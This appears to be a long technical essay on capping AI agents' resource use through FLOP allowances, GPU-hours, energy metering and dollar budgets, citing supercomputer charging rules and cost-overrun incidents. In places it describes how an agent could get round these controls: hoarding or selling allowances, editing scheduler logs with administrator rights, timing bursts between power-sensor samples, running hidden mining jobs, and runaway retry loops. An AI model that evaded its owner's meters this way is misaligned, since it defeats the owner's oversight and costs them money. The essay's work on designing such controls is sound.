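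The proposal does not specify how a regulator would count the FLOPs. A company could overstate its output by 20%, and receive 20% more allowances, just by counting operations that its chips skipped. BOINC could check a volunteer's claim by sending the same job to a second machine, but a regulator would find it much harder to rerun a year of a company's traffic.

An owner could set up a similar market among agents, so that those with little to do could sell their FLOPs to busier ones. But an allowance that an agent can save or sell becomes one of its assets. An agent that saved 10¹⁷ FLOPs a day for a month could use 3 × 10¹⁸ in one afternoon, or sell them for whatever other agents offered.

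## Hours of hardware: how supercomputer centres charge across machines

Publicly funded supercomputer centres have divided computing time among researchers for decades, and they usually count hours of machine time instead of operations. BOINC's developers rejected hours because volunteers' devices differed so much in speed. A centre owns its machines, so it can set a rate for each one. It still has to keep allowances fair when it replaces a machine or when researchers can choose between several.

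### NERSC's node-hour

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) is a US government facility in Berkeley, California. Its Perlmutter supercomputer consists of thousands of nodes, each a computer in its own right. Some have only ordinary processors (CPUs), while others also have four Nvidia A100 GPUs. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* gives the formula for what a job costs in node-hours:

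charge = hours × nodes × queue factor × machine factor

The queue factor depends on how long the researcher is willing to wait. It is 1 for ordinary jobs and 2 for premium jobs, which start sooner. The premium factor rises to 4 once a project has spent 20% of its allowance on premium jobs. A job that NERSC may interrupt after two hours is charged the full rate for those two hours, then half the rate on CPU nodes or a quarter on GPU nodes. Running such a job on three CPU nodes for four hours would therefore cost 3 × (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) = 9 node-hours. NERSC's example gives 6 because it applies the discount to all four hours. A project with no allowance left can still run jobs at the lowest priority, with a factor of 0.

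NERSC charges ordinary jobs on 128 or more GPU nodes at half the normal rate, which leaves room for gaming. A researcher who needs 100 nodes for ten hours would be charged 1,000 node-hours, but only 640 if they reserved 128 nodes and left 28 idle. This is an inference from the published rule, not a reported practice. Hartman-Baker (2024), in *Big Jobs Discount, Retroactive to January Now on Perlmutter*, announced that NERSC would also apply the discount to jobs that had already run that year, so a past charge of 2,000 node-hours became 1,000 although the job had occupied the same hardware.

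Centres use queue factors and discounts to influence what researchers do. An owner who borrows the formula for AI agents should keep the plain node-hours in a separate column, or a change of policy will look like a change in use.

NERSC says the machine factor accounts for how fast and how scarce a type of node is. Both types of Perlmutter node have a factor of 1, although they aren't equivalent. NERSC allocates CPU and GPU hours separately and doesn't let researchers exchange one for the other, so it needs no rate between them. NLR, a US energy laboratory, uses one unit for both and charges ten times as much for a GPU node as for a CPU node on its Kestrel machine. The GPU node's peak speed is about 29 times as high, but many programs run far below a chip's peak. Moving a program to the GPU node saves units only if it runs more than ten times as fast there.

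### Replacing the reference machine

NERSC has redefined its unit several times as its machines aged. One charged hour originally meant an hour on an IBM SP Power3, and in 2009 NERSC made a Cray XT4 the reference. NERSC's *How usage is charged* later set rates relative to a machine called Hopper.

NERSC's *2022 ERCAP Guide* replaced the old "NERSC hour" with a new unit, one hour on a Perlmutter CPU node. Perlmutter's predecessor, Cori, had two types of node, which had been charged at 80 and 140 NERSC hours for each hour of use. The guide divided both rates by 400, giving 0.20 and 0.35 in the new unit. A project that had used a million NERSC hours would ask for 2,500 node-hours to do about the same work.

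The rate of 0.20 implies that a Perlmutter node does as much work as five of Cori's slower nodes, but NERSC based the rate on a "typical" program. If a project's program ran only 2.5 times as fast on Perlmutter, the project would need twice the converted allowance to do the same work. BOINC's benchmark scores had the same weakness.

A centre can tell its users in advance when a rate may change. Empire AI, a research consortium in New York State, counts one GPU-hour on its second machine as two GPU-hours on its first. *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* (Harrison, 2025) says this rate will hold until a third machine begins operating in about June 2027.

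### Credits for many machines

ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers access to machines at many centres. For all but the largest projects, it awards credits that researchers exchange for time on a machine of their choice. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* values a credit at about one core-hour (one processor core for an hour) or one gigabyte of storage, though the rate varies between machines.

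The largest entry-level award from ACCESS is 400,000 credits. According to Purdue RCAC's *Get Access to Anvil*, this converts to about 334,000 core-hours or 6,000 A100 GPU-hours on Anvil, Purdue University's supercomputer. The rate is about 1.2 credits per core-hour and 67 per GPU-hour. ACCESS releases half the credits at the start and half after a progress report. The first 200,000 would convert to about 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to reserve one A100 for 125 days.

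On DeltaAI, an Illinois machine with newer, H100-generation chips, the same credits buy roughly half as many hours. Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI* directs requests for less than 11,250 H100-hours to the two lower award levels, and ACCESS's *Use credits* caps the higher of these at 1.5 million credits. Dividing credits by hours suggests a rate of about 133 credits an hour, at which 200,000 credits buy 1,500 hours. University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program* gives 7 hours for 1,000 credits, which matches that rate if 7.5 was rounded down.

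Each centre sets its own rate. Since March 2025, when ACCESS announced its *Variable Marketplace* (2025), centres have been able to change their rates easily in response to demand. ACCESS's *Variable Marketplace RP Documentation* describes a base rate, which should stay fairly stable, and temporary discounts with fixed dates for underused machines. Rate changes don't affect hours that a researcher has already bought. A centre can also refuse an exchange if its machine is busy or unsuitable for the work.

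An ACCESS credit is therefore closer to money than to a measure of computing. Similar credits for AI agents would need careful refund rules. Researchers can turn unused hours back into credits, according to notes by the Zwicky Transient Facility, an astronomy project. If an agent bought 100 credits' worth of hours at a 20% discount and later returned them at the full rate, it would gain 20 credits without running anything. Refunding the price the agent paid would prevent this.

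### Reservation and use

GPU-hours count reserved time, so an agent that reserves a chip for an hour and spends 45 minutes waiting for test results uses as many GPU-hours as one that writes text for the whole hour. NERSC likewise charges for 100 nodes if a job reserves 100 and runs on one, because nobody else could use the other 99. Jetstream2, a research cloud that takes ACCESS credits, still charges 75% of the normal rate for a suspended machine and 50% for one that is switched off.

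Charging for reserved GPU-hours is reasonable if the aim is to limit how much hardware an agent keeps from others. It also gives the agent a reason to release a chip while it waits, although reloading a large model can take minutes. But GPU-hours are a poor measure of how much computing the agent did. *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) and new Service Units(SU) Charge Model* (2025), from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), reports that users of its Wulver cluster reserved the GPUs about 85 to 95% of the time, while average compute utilisation was only about 25 to 50%.

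The usual utilisation figure can be misleading. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, reports the share of recent time in which at least one program routine was running on the chip. A routine that ran continuously on one of an A100's 108 processing units would show as 100%, even if the other 107 were idle, so an owner can't use this figure to convert chip time into FLOPs. Other counters on the chip record how many processing units are active and how often the tensor cores work, and these are better for judging whether an agent makes good use of its chip.

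### Shared and partitioned chips

Many jobs don't need a whole GPU, so a centre can divide one. Nvidia's partitioning system splits an A100 into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory and processing units. NJIT charges 16 units an hour for a whole 80-gigabyte A100 and charges for a part by its share of the memory, so the charge for a 10-gigabyte part is 2 units an hour. It charges extra for processor cores or ordinary memory.

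Each of these parts has an eighth of the chip's memory and a seventh of the processing units available to partitions, and a centre can reasonably charge by either share. NJIT charges an eighth of the whole chip's rate for each part, so seven users with one part each would be charged 14 units in total, while one user of the whole chip would be charged 16. Penn State ICDS's *Service Details and Rates* lists 50.55 credits for a whole A100 and 7.22 for a part, almost exactly a seventh, so seven users there are together charged for the whole chip.

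A GPU charge can also depend on the other resources a job requests. Under its *Job Accounting* rules for DeltaAI, NCSA charges for as many chips as it takes to supply the ordinary memory or processor cores a job requests. Each chip has 120 gigabytes of that memory, so a job that requests one GPU and 300 gigabytes should be charged for three chips. (NCSA's example gives two.) An agent that requested too much memory would be charged GPU-hours for chips it never used.

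When a chip is partitioned, the owner can at least assign each part to one agent. Dividing usage is much harder when one copy of a model serves many agents at once. Suppose a chip serves 20 agents for an hour and one of them receives half the tokens. Dividing the hour equally gives this agent 0.05 GPU-hours, and dividing it in proportion to tokens gives 0.5. Counting only the extra time the chip was occupied because of this agent may give zero, since the owner had reserved the chip for the full hour anyway. The total of one GPU-hour is certain, but each agent's share depends on the rule the owner picks.

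### Conversion to a reference chip

To add up hours on different chips, an owner can convert them into hours on a reference chip. Epoch AI does something similar when it estimates how much AI hardware companies have. It expresses a mixture of chips in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. The result depends on which speed, and for some purposes speed isn't what matters. Here are Nvidia's specifications for the 40-gigabyte A100 and the common 80-gigabyte H100:

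| Basis of comparison | A100 | H100 | A100-hours per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory size | 40 GB | 80 GB | 2.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.56 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 2.2 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 3.2 |
| Operations per second with an 8-bit floating-point model | 312 trillion, in 16-bit | 1,979 trillion | 6.3 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The last row differs so much from the one above because the A100 has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and must do those calculations in 16-bit. A thousand A100s would be 315 H100 equivalents by 16-bit speed, 158 by the last row and about 465 by bandwidth. The name "A100" is also ambiguous, since Nvidia sold an 80-gigabyte version with faster memory, which lowers the bandwidth ratio to about 1.6.

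The H100-to-A100 ratios that centres use are near the low end of the table. Illinois Computes treats an H100-hour as roughly two A100-hours. NSCC Singapore's *Strategic Resource Allocation Policy, Pricing* sets a basic price of S$0.98 an hour for the H100 and S$0.44 for the A100 from July 2026, a ratio of 2.2. Yet Carol Song, chief scientist at the centre that runs Anvil, says in a Purdue RCAC announcement that the H100 is up to nine times as fast as the A100, a best case that exceeds every ratio in the table.

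Comparing GPUs by peak arithmetic speed alone ignores differences in memory. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100 equivalent, but its memory is larger and about 1.43 times as fast. Singapore charges S$1.41 an hour for it, 1.44 times the H100's price. The H200's rate is 3.2 times the A100's in Singapore and three times the A100's on the Illinois machine Delta, where ACCESS lists rates that reflect relative cost. The University of Kentucky's *SLURM Charges* gives a ratio of 3.4 but describes the H200 rate as still under evaluation.

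The right basis for an agent depends on what its model spends time on. Bandwidth is the better guide when the model writes text for a few users at a time, and arithmetic speed is better when it reads long documents or serves many requests together. The safest method is probably to run a sample of the agent's own tasks on both chips and use the ratio of the times. At Delta's rate of three units per H200 hour, a job that takes 30 hours on an A100 would use 45 units if an H200 finished it in 15 hours, but 18 units if the H200 finished it in six. ACCESS's *Delta GPU* recommends the H200 for jobs that need a lot of memory or use 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, which covers most language models.

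### Records that don't depend on the agent

The best argument for GPU-hours is that the hardware's owner can record them without trusting the agent or seeing its prompts, code or model. A centre's scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, already records who has which chip and for how long. In a sample log in NCSA's *Job Accounting* for Delta, one job held a single GPU for 1,372 seconds, or 0.38 hours, and was charged 0.38 units. GPU-hours also include time the agent spends running something other than its model, such as a cryptocurrency miner, though the log would not show what the chip was doing.

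The owner can also limit the charge before the work begins. An agent that reserves two chips for at most five hours cannot use more than ten GPU-hours on them. DeltaAI's scheduler won't start a job if the project's balance is too small for the chips and time it requests. NERSC finalises its accounts once a day and only then restricts projects that have run out, so a project can exceed its allocation in the meantime. That delay may be acceptable for a research group but is risky for an agent that can start a hundred jobs in a minute.

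These advantages depend on keeping the scheduler and its log out of the agent's reach. An agent with administrator rights might start programs without going through the scheduler, or edit the log. The log also doesn't record the agent's use of chips elsewhere.

Customers who buy model calls never see GPU-hours. The provider could report each answer's share of chip time, but the customer could not check the time or the rule for dividing it. To cap an agent in GPU-hours, the customer would have to rent chips and run an open model on them, and would also pay for the chips' idle time.

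## Energy: Google's measurement of Gemini prompts

A GPU-hour counts an idle chip the same as a busy one, but an energy measurement reflects the difference because a chip draws more power when it works harder. In August 2025, Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in everyday service used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May of that year.

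### What Google counted

Any such figure depends on its measurement boundary, the set of equipment whose energy it includes. Google's boundary has four parts:

| Part | What it covers | Wh per median prompt | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | the AI chips, while they serve the model | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | the ordinary computer that runs the chips | 0.06 | 0.20 |
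| Idle machines | reserve capacity for surges and failures | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Overhead | cooling, power conversion and other site equipment | 0.02 | 0.24 |

Google measured the power at each machine's power supply and multiplied it by the time the machine was assigned to a model. It then scaled the result up for overhead, which averages 9% across its data centres, and divided by the number of prompts the model received over a day or longer. The measurement excludes training, external networks and users' devices.

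Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the "median prompt" is one model's average energy per prompt. To choose the model, Google ranked its models by their average energy per prompt and found the one that served the middle prompt. A one-line question and a long document sent to that model would both count as 0.24 Wh. If an owner used this figure for every prompt an agent sent, the agent's energy total would depend only on the number of prompts.

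Elsworth and colleagues also give a narrow figure of 0.10 Wh, which is similar to earlier benchmarks. It covers only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Leaving out the other equipment accounts for 0.10 Wh of the difference from the full figure of 0.24 Wh, and choosing the best sites accounts for 0.04 Wh. An energy cap therefore has to state its boundary. If an owner uses the narrow figure to set a cap of 100 Wh for 1,000 prompts, but the provider meters the full boundary, the agent will stop after about 417 prompts.

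### A fixed cap while efficiency improves

According to Google, the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies a starting point of about 7.9 Wh. A cap of 1 kWh would have covered about 126 median prompts at the start of that year and 4,167 at the end. To keep the allowance at 126 prompts, the owner would have had to lower the cap to about 30 Wh by the end of the year. Even with a reset every three months, the allowance would have grown 2.4-fold between resets if the fall was even, at about 25% a month.

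Google attributes a 23-fold reduction in the median prompt's energy use to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to better use of its machines. The 1.4-fold reduction is unrelated to what an agent does. The 23-fold reduction may partly reflect a change in which model served the median prompt, so energy use per prompt could have fallen much less for an agent that stayed on one model.

A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of electricity in both years, so the cap still limits the agent's electricity use. But like a fixed FLOP cap, it allows more work as models improve.

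### The accuracy of power sensors

An owner with a few servers may rely on the power sensor built into each GPU. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these sensors on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs from 12 generations, including ten A100s and ten H100s. They ran a program that switched each chip between high and low power at regular intervals, and used the readings to work out how the sensor sampled. They also wired an external meter between the power supply and each card they had in their laboratory.

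On the A100 and H100, the sensor produced a new reading every 100 milliseconds but averaged power over only the last 25, so it missed 75% of the running time. The H100 also offers a reading averaged over a full second. When the power was steady, most readings were within 5% of the true value. Nvidia's documentation lists the error as within 5 watts, but 5% of an H100's 700-watt maximum is 35 watts.

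The errors in energy were larger. Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary programs on an A100 and an RTX 3090, a gaming card. When they ran a program once and used the readings uncorrected, the measured energy was wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%. They reduced the error to about 5% by repeating each program many times, adding short delays so that the sensor caught different parts of it, and discarding the first readings.

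An owner can't ask an agent to repeat its job 32 times just to measure its energy use. But the largest errors probably don't apply to an agent that writes text for minutes at a time. A small model on an H100 can write a token in about 7 milliseconds, so each 25-millisecond window covers several tokens and should be fairly typical of the rest of the run. Short bursts of work are more of a problem. An agent that could fit them into the gaps between windows would appear almost idle, although Yang and colleagues found no way for a user to synchronise a program with the sensor.

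Software updates can also change the readings. On the RTX 3090, one version of Nvidia's driver shortened the averaging period from a second to a tenth of a second, and a later version changed it back.

A meter on a rack or a building's supply avoids these problems. It measures the current in the cable, outside the computer. Unless a program can access the system that stores the readings, it can lower them only by drawing less power through that cable. The meter also covers the processors, memory and fans that the chip's sensor leaves out, but it gives one total for everything on the cable. If a chip serves 50 agents at once, the total doesn't show how much power each one was responsible for.

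### Dividing shared power among agents

A chip reads the model's weights once per step, and each step writes the next token for every request in a batch. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on energy use in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, using an H100 running a model with 7 billion parameters. A step used 2.66 joules when it wrote one token for a single request and 9.15 joules when it wrote one for each of 256 requests. The larger batch used 0.036 joules per token, about a seventieth as much as the single request.

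The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a shared cost. It assigns each request the energy it would add to the requests already present, averaged over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose reading the weights takes 2 joules per step and two requests share a step. Whichever joins first adds 2 joules and the other adds none, so each request's share is 1 joule on average. If requests A and B start together, and A writes ten tokens while B writes four, they share four steps and A runs alone for the other six. A's share is 16 joules and B's is 4, plus the energy of the work that each request adds by itself.

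Measuring the Shapley value directly requires running every possible combination of requests, which takes 255 runs for eight requests and more than 4 billion for 32. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for sets of eight requests in an earlier study from the same group, *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*. They found that dividing energy in proportion to tokens assigned about a quarter of it to the wrong requests. Requests with long prompts tended to be assigned too much, because a model reads tokens in far fewer steps than it writes them.

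The newer study avoids most of these runs. A test of 3 to 18 minutes measures the shared and separate energy for a given model and chip, and the server's log records which requests took part in each step. With 8 to 128 requests arriving over time, this method assigned at most about 3% of the energy to the wrong requests, compared with 10 to 36% when the energy was divided by tokens. A simpler version, which keeps a running total for each request while the server works, misassigned about 4 to 6% of the energy in two tests. That should be accurate enough for a cap that has to stop an agent during a job.

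A request's fair share of the energy still depends on other people's traffic. When Luo and colleagues served the same 32 requests in a batch of 256 instead of a batch of 32, the requests' shares fell to between 29% and 86% of what they had been. An agent with a fixed energy cap could therefore do up to three times as much by waiting until the server was busy, which would also save real energy.

The owner must also decide whether to divide the shared energy among requests or among agents. If one agent has three of the four requests in a step and a second agent has the other, dividing by request assigns the first agent three quarters of the shared energy, while dividing by agent assigns it half. If the energy is divided by agent, the first agent could add requests without increasing its share of the energy used to read the weights.

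At least one company already bills by the kilowatt-hour. Neuralwatt (2026) announced a service that charges a flat $5 per kilowatt-hour for running AI models. It divides a server's energy among the requests in progress according to their tokens. In Luo and colleagues' tests, this rule assigned 10 to 18% of the energy to the wrong requests. A flat price per kilowatt-hour passes energy savings on to customers, but a provider also earns more from a job when its machines waste power.

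### Energy per agent task

Measurements of whole agent tasks are still rare. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, describes the energy consumption of agentic AI as "largely unexplored".

In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy a coding agent used on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. The agent used a model with 27 billion parameters and ran alone on a server with two Nvidia GPUs. A task took about 2,989 kilojoules (0.83 kWh), excluding the building's cooling. The GPUs' own counters recorded only 56% of the server's energy.

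The agent used 63 times as much energy for each token it wrote as the same server did when it answered many chat requests together. This was partly because no other requests shared the energy used to read the model's weights. The agent also reread a growing record of its work and left the server idle while its tools ran. On a busy shared server, the same tasks would probably have used much less energy, so 0.83 kWh is a poor estimate of what a commercial agent uses. Simon P. Couch, a heavy user of Claude Code, estimates that his daily use equals about 4,400 typical queries (cited in Willison, 2026). At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per query, that would be about 1.1 kWh a day.

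In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied much smaller jobs, mostly single questions whose answers a program could check. They ran 11,621 of these jobs with eight models on three kinds of machine. In one example, an agent failed twice at a reasoning question and returned an answer on its third attempt. The three attempts used 487 joules (0.14 Wh), about a six-thousandth of the coding agent's average, and the last one alone used 159 joules. For a cap, the owner should count every attempt as it happens, since a failed attempt used about as much energy as a successful one.

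They also compared agents with a single call to the same model. For each correct result, the agent used between 0.04 and 51 times as much energy as the single call. It used more in 41 of 45 comparisons. It used less only on a calculation, which the agent passed to a calculator and the single call usually got wrong. Because the range is so wide, an owner would have to set the cap from measurements of the kind of task the agent does.

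Measured energy also depends on which programs are metered. When Panigrahy and colleagues metered only the agent's own program, they recorded about 5 or 6% of the energy, because the model ran in a separate program on the GPU.

### Computation that other units miss

Every computation uses power, regardless of its model, chip, number format or price, so an energy meter can record work that token and FLOP counts leave out. While the coding agent's tools ran, the GPUs' power fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the CPUs stayed active and averaged 333 watts over the whole test, nearly a quarter of the server's total. A script that kept them running at that level for a week would use 56 kWh, however few tokens it took to write. An energy meter would also record unauthorised cryptocurrency mining.

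A ranking by energy can reverse a ranking by tokens. *Long Live the Librarian!* compared three systems of software-writing agents, and the one that used the fewest tokens used the most energy. It also reused the fewest stored tokens, which take much less energy than new ones, so its low token total was misleading.

The owner can also compare the meter's total with the energy assigned to known requests. A large gap would suggest that something unrecorded is running, but small jobs could go undetected within the measurement error. On 1,000 chips drawing 700 watts each, a 5% error is 35 kilowatts, enough to run 50 of the chips at full power.

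Like a scheduler's log, an energy meter misses anything the agent runs on machines elsewhere.

Machine settings can also change how much energy the same work uses. When Luo and colleagues lowered the power limit of each GPU from 400 to 300 watts, the model generated text at about a third of the speed and used 2.5 times as much energy per token. An agent with a fixed energy cap would have been able to generate far fewer tokens after this change, even though it was meant to save power.

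### Money and credentials

Energy use measures only consumption, so it doesn't count a bank balance, a password or permission to open accounts while the agent merely holds it, and using any of these takes very little energy. If an agent needs 100 tokens to order a transfer, the order takes 92 joules at the busy chat server's rate of 0.92 joules per token, whether it moves $10 or $1 million. At Neuralwatt's price, $1 million would buy 200,000 kWh of computing.

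Lowering the energy cap would not solve this, because an agent needs far more energy to do ordinary work than to spend everything in its account. The owner needs a separate limit on payments and a list of the agent's credentials. The energy cap then covers computing on machines the owner can meter, including any computing the agent does with a password it was never supposed to have.

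## Dollars: spending caps while prices fall

A dollar meter counts a payment in full, whether the money goes to a model provider, a cloud company or anyone else, while an energy meter barely registers it. Owners need a dollar meter most when an agent spends far more than they expected. Some such cases are now documented, though the best-known one is hard to confirm.

### Sixty-three overruns

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents ran up unintended costs. Khan searched the GitHub bug reports of 21 open-source projects for words such as "cost", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. In 63 of these, a user described an actual overrun. Most of the others were requests for a spending limit or developers' admissions that their software lacked one. A second person sorted the reports into four types without seeing the original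 labels, and matched those labels 89% of the time.

The most common cause among all 110 reports was an agent that kept retrying (27 reports). Another 22 concerned costs that users could not see properly, and 11 concerned agents that handed work to several other agents at once. The two raters agreed only moderately on causes, so these counts are rough.

The largest loss was about $2,150. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days when the program got stuck in a loop while condensing its own record of the work. In another case, a component that observed an agent's work used as many as 2 million tokens in a single call.

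Khan found no case in which anybody stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it, although developers fixed several of the bugs within two days. The method partly explains this, because people report a bug after it has cost them money. The catalogue also can't show how common overruns are, because Khan picked projects partly for having such reports. In a separate check of 20 popular agent projects, chosen without the cost-related keywords, 12 had similar reports.

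Overruns inside companies rarely appear on GitHub. Jenkins, a chief executive who builds his own agents, told Fortune (2026) that one of them had run up about $1,000 in a weekend.

### The $47,000 bill

The most widely repeated overrun is much larger, supposedly $47,000. Two of the four agents in a market-research system reportedly asked each other for clarification for eleven days, until the team received the bill. Ye and Tan (2026) open *Agent Contracts* with this story, citing only an article of 14 November 2025 on the website Tech Startups. Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, describes the article as a report of Teja Kusireddy's account. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story further back, to a post on the blogging site Medium.

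The original source is therefore a single first-person account. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes it to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such failures, and warns that it is promotional.

The figures don't add up either. ZenML gives weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658, and doesn't explain the other $21,342. The loop may have continued after the fourth week. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, Data Party THU's condensed repost of the first-person version, doesn't say when the team shut the system down, but ZenML puts the whole $47,000 within four weeks.

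Some details seem to have been added in the retelling. Anhaia calculated that eleven days is about 264 hours, and noted that the Medium post mentions only "four LangChain agents", without giving their roles. Vectara's list of agent failures, *awesome-agent-failures*, now records a 264-hour loop between an "Analyzer" and a "Verifier".

None of the fuller accounts reproduces an invoice or names the provider that sent it, so the bill remains unconfirmed, though it is possible. If the loop alone cost $47,000, the two agents spent about $3 a minute. At the $3 per million input tokens that Anhaia's sample code assumes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, they would have needed to read a million tokens a minute, for example in five calls of 200,000 tokens each. Khan's catalogue includes similar loops, but with much smaller losses.

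### Refusing a call before it runs

A dollar meter multiplies an agent's usage by a price table:

cost of a call = tokens of each kind × price of that kind, added up, plus any other charges

GitHub's AI Credits, worth a cent each, work this way. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), which reports the cost of the AI work that went into it, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, $0.20 for input read from the cache and $20 for output. At those prices, a call that reads 100,000 cached tokens and 5,000 new ones, then writes 2,000, costs $0.02 + $0.02 + $0.04 = $0.08.

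Before the call, the meter can estimate the input but not how much the model will write. The safe method is to reserve enough for the longest answer the owner allows. With an output limit of 8,000 tokens, the meter would reserve $0.20 for this call and refuse the call if less than that remained. Afterwards it would read the provider's usage report and return the unused $0.12 to the budget. When the invoice arrives, the owner can compare it with the meter's total.

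Khan built a library for the programming language Rust that reserves money in this way. In one test, an agent with a two-cent cap kept retrying a task. Five other tools exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's library never did. Three of the five limited the number of steps, and the other two checked the cost only after each call. The 30 runs were almost identical because Khan had switched off the model's randomness, but the library also stayed within its cap in 160 runs with varied settings. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did equally well, so the advantage came from reserving money in advance, not Rust.

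Rust helped prevent overspending when several agents shared a budget. In Khan's example, three agents share 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each agent is about to make a call that costs 23. All three check the balance, see 60 and go ahead before any records its spending, so together they spend 69. They overspent in all 30 trials. A lock, which makes the agents check and reserve one at a time, prevents the error if the programmer remembers to include it. Khan's library doesn't allow a program to copy a budget or spend it twice, so the faulty version won't compile.

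Cautious reservations leave money unused. When Khan divided the 60 units equally, each agent had 20 but needed to reserve 31, so none could start. In a trial with 40 tasks and a five-cent cap, the library ran 22 tasks and refused 18, although it had spent only 4.04 cents. Asking the provider to count the tokens beforehand brings the reservation close to the real cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

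Khan's guarantee also requires the output limit to cover everything the provider charges for. So it doesn't apply to reasoning models whose hidden tokens fall outside that limit, but it can apply to models such as Fable 5.2, whose limit includes them.

### Where the meter and the invoice disagree

A price table can be wrong or out of date. Anhaia's sample meter lists Claude Haiku 4.5's output at $4 per million tokens, while Khan's experiments use $5. With the lower figure, an agent that mostly wrote text could spend almost $125 under a $100 cap. The table also needs the conditions attached to each price. *PCF All The Way Down* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output, but $20 and $75 at long-context rates, so it gives its costs as a range.

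Cached tokens can make a meter record too much or too little. A meter that charged the ordinary price for all the input in the earlier Opus 5.5 example would record $0.46 instead of $0.08 and stop the agent far too early. Anhaia's meter would record too little, because it adds up only ordinary input and output, and Anthropic reports cached tokens separately. If an owner switched on caching without changing the meter, it would record $0.06 for that call. It would also miss the cost of first storing the 100,000 tokens, which is $0.50 if the cache lasts five minutes.

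If the owner's software cancels an answer while the model is still writing, the provider's final usage figure may never arrive. It is then safer for the meter to keep the full reservation than to return money to the budget.

Discounts make a meter based on list prices too strict. With a 20% discount, a $100 cap would stop the agent when the real bill reached $80. Under a flat subscription, the meter shows charges that will never be billed. *PCF All The Way Down* reports notional costs like these, multiplying tokens by published prices instead of using actual bills.

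When a meter is off by a steady percentage, the owner can correct it by comparing its total with the invoice. If the meter recorded $900 and the invoice came to $990, the owner could multiply future estimates by 1.1 until someone found the cause. An average price per token is a cruder correction because it changes when agents write more or use the cache less. *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill*, Tokita's blog post about an open-source agent project, reports one month's use as 603 billion tokens for $1,305,088.81, an average of about $2.16 per million tokens.

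Some providers also enforce spending limits that customers set. Khan considers these stronger than a meter in the customer's software, which faulty code can bypass. They usually apply to a whole account and can't cover several providers, so Khan recommends them as an outer limit, with a separate budget within it for each agent.

### Prices per token and per task

Even if the meter is accurate, a fixed dollar cap allows different amounts of work as prices change. According to Stanford's AI Index Report 2025, a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. A $100 cap would have bought 5 million tokens in 2022 and about 1.4 billion in 2024. The price fell 19-fold per year, but an agent benefited only if its owner let it switch to newer models.

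Falling prices per token overstate how much cheaper a job has become if newer models write more tokens for it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by pricing whole benchmark tests. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer at the time. They estimated that, among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The programming estimate is the least certain because it rests on only 21 prices.

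Individual rates differed widely from the averages. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of achieving a score in the highest group fell 31-fold a year, but in the lowest group it fell only 1.7-fold. But the cost of running the best models of the day on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A fixed dollar cap would therefore have become looser for an agent doing the same jobs each year and tighter for an agent that always used the best model.

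It is less clear whether completed tasks are getting cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplies each model's listed price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tasks, then adjusts for quality. From April 2025, the resulting index rises by 0.31 a year, with an interval from −0.61 to 1.45. The size of some of the paper's other figures implies that these are changes in the natural logarithm. If so, the best estimate is a rise of 36% a year, with an interval from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold rise.

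These results don't refute Gundlach and colleagues. The index can't distinguish a rise from a fall, and it starts a year later than their data. Its token counts all date from July or August 2026, but the study also applies them to earlier months. The index also covers few of the cheapest models at a given level of ability, whose prices Gundlach and colleagues found falling fastest.

### Indexing a cap

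An owner who wants a cap to keep its meaning can adjust it for price changes, as governments adjust pensions for inflation:

cap now = old cap × price now ÷ price then

With the GPT-3.5 figures, a $100 cap from November 2022 would have become $100 × 0.07 ÷ 20 = $0.35 by October 2024, which still bought 5 million tokens. The result depends on which price the owner puts into the formula. The table applies several of the trends above to a $100 cap for one year.

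| Price used as the index | Change in a year | New cap |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, lowest group of scores (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.7-fold fall | $59 |
| A given benchmark score, overall (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold fall | $10 to $20 |
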